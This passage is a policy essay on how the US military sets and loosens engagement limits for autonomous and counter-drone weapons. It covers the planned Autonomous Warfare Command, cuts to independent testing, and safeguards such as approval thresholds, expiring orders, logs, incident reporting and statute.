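The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on countering unmanned aircraft systems, says that the department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria". The department's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* says that trained contractors may operate counter-drone equipment.

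The old fence-line rule was hard to defend because a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last kilometre to a fence in 50 seconds, so a crew that had to wait for it to cross would often act too late. Broad criteria are less dangerous when a person applies them, because that person can recognise a child's toy or a lost hobbyist. They become a problem if a base later automates the response. "Totality of circumstances" is too vague to program, so the programmer would choose the real limits, and a senior official might never see them.

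### A new command and a smaller test office

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change who sets limits as well as who buys the weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that Hegseth wants it to link frontline operators with engineers in fast cycles of adaptation and to move decisions and money closer to combat units. A 30 November memorandum requires the team building the command to consult Congress on its proposed powers by the end of December and to have a nominee for commander ready by 7 January. If Congress passes no legislation, Vincent reports, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

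Nothing published so far lets the command authorise autonomous attacks or skip the senior review. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and win the "cost exchange", meaning that the enemy's losses should cost more than its own side's. A single command could help keep limits consistent, because its staff would see how the same weapon behaves in every region. But people who are rewarded for speed will be tempted to skip new tests after a software update if they also decide whether those tests are needed.

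The usual safeguard against that temptation is an independent tester, but the Pentagon is shrinking its own. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 46 people, roughly half its previous staff, saying much of its work duplicated that of others. According to the Arms Control Association, the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, though Congress has the final say.

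The two-thirds cut is more likely to reduce outside scrutiny than the number of missions flown, because the military services carry out most of the tests themselves. The office oversees the services' test plans and reports to Congress, and a smaller staff will have to leave more of those plans unexamined. If missions did fall by two-thirds, from 3,000 clean missions to 1,000, testers could show only that the breach rate was below 0.3% instead of 0.1%.

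### Reviewing weapons while they are being built

Review can be spread across development instead of coming only at the end. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, accept that the present process is too slow for weapons that use machine learning. A force gains by retraining its models on recent battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. If reviewers find a defect only at the end, developers must also redo every version built on top of it.

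Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, where developers can consult them from the beginning. Evidence for the legal review, the directive's senior review and the test programme would accumulate during the weapon's development. They prefer this to cutting requirements because many rules that look unnecessary were written in response to accidents, some of them deadly.

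An adviser who asks in the second month how a munition detects that its time limit has expired can prevent a year of redesign. But companies would choose whether to use the advisers, so a company with something to hide could leave them out. Advisers who have worked on a design for two years may also find it hard to judge that design impartially. The officials who approve the weapon should therefore not be the same people as the advisers, and they should have access to the advice that the company rejected.

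Continuous review would help most with retraining and other changes that developers make. It would help little when a commander extends a time window, because the extension comes long after the advisers have finished their work and requires no new software.

### Why commanders may not want looser limits

There is a serious argument that this danger is exaggerated. Commanders depend on knowing what their forces will do, and a weapon that may attack almost anything is hard to plan around. It can destroy a bridge they need or hit a unit that has advanced faster than expected. Commanders also have strong reasons to avoid friendly fire, which halts operations, brings investigations and strains alliances, as when a US Patriot battery killed two British airmen in 2003.

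Three cases support this, and in each one a force had more automated firepower than it was willing to use. Aegis crews distrust their automatic modes, and Patriot commanders kept launchers on standby after that incident. In 2007 the US Army sent three armed ground robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq. A person controlled every shot by radio, but soldiers reportedly never fired them in combat.

Limits that are too tight also lead to deaths. If a weapon does not attack a launcher because the launcher is 300 metres outside the permitted square, that launcher may hit a city that evening. Staff who widen the square the next day are applying what they learned, and envelopes would be useless if every extension were treated as a moral failure. Forces also sometimes correct themselves, as the tightening in Gaza from November 2023 and the nuclear review of 1968 show.

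This account explains well why commanders are careful near their own troops, but it gives much less reason to expect care where none of their own people are at risk. Some US commanders were reluctant to lay mines in 1991 because they feared for their own troops, and that fear does not arise deep behind enemy lines. A loitering munition searching a district 150 kilometres away poses no danger to the force that launched it, and that force may never learn whom it hit. The pressures that restrained Patriot crews would hardly affect such a force.

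Fear also leads commanders and governments to loosen limits quickly. Israel widened its thresholds within hours of an attack, Eisenhower acted because he feared a surprise strike, and states on Russia's border left the mine ban after watching the invasion of Ukraine. Peacetime caution is therefore poor evidence of what a force will do in the first week of a war, especially if enemy jamming has already made weapons that need no operator more attractive.

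### Safeguards against loosening

| Safeguard | What it does well | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher approval for changes | Makes someone outside the headquarters repeat the judgement | Staff make many small changes, each below the level that needs approval |
| Expiry by default | Restores the narrow limit if nobody acts | Commanders renew without checking |
| Logs | Show who changed which limit, and when | Nobody reads them |
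| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns that no single unit can see | Units miss their mistakes or hide them |
| Statute | Stops the department from changing the rule alone | Exceptions and vague terms swallow the rule |

Requiring higher approval for larger changes works only if officials count the total change since a senior officer last approved the whole envelope. Suppose a headquarters may extend any limit by up to 25% at a time without asking. Five such extensions multiply a limit by 1.25⁵, or about 3. If staff do this to both area and time, the expected number of wrongful attacks per mission rises about ninefold, from 0.016 to 0.15, without approval from anyone above the headquarters.

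Expiry by default is the most useful safeguard for individual orders because the weapon loses its authority to attack if everyone is too busy to think about the envelope. Renewal can still become a routine signature. To prevent that, the software could refuse a new window until someone enters the time and source of a fresh check of the ground. A dishonest officer could invent a reconnaissance flight, but that is a much more deliberate act than pressing "renew", and investigators can check whether the flight took place.

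Logs make the other safeguards enforceable. A useful entry records the old and new values, the reason for the change and who made it. The log should cover changes to classifier thresholds as well as coordinates. The force should store it outside the munition, which destroys itself, and someone outside the unit has to read it. A monthly list of every limit now wider than first approved would take a few minutes to review and would expose gradual loosening that isn't visible in any single entry.

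The incident repository in the Senate committee's draft defence bill would collect near misses as well as failures. For an envelope, near misses should include attacks that a monitor blocked. A rising number of blocked attacks might mean the enemy has adapted, a retrained policy performs worse or the limit is too tight, and staff should find out which before widening the limit. People report their own errors more readily when they do not expect punishment. In civil aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports since 1976, and pilots who report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. A military version would have to exclude suspected war crimes from that protection.

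Statutes are better suited to setting procedures than numerical limits. A legal maximum of four hours would be too long for a road through a town and pointless for a ship's missile defence. Congress could instead specify who must approve a change and which records the department must keep. Laws can change too, as the mine-ban withdrawals show. But the governments that withdrew had to act in public and wait six months, while a commander can loosen an order overnight.

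The rules need an exception for emergencies, or crews will find ways around them. One option is to let a commander widen a limit immediately for two hours. The next headquarters would be notified automatically and would have to approve any extension. Tightening a limit should be much easier. Any officer on watch who sees refugees on the road, for example, should be able to shrink the permitted area or close the time window without asking anyone.
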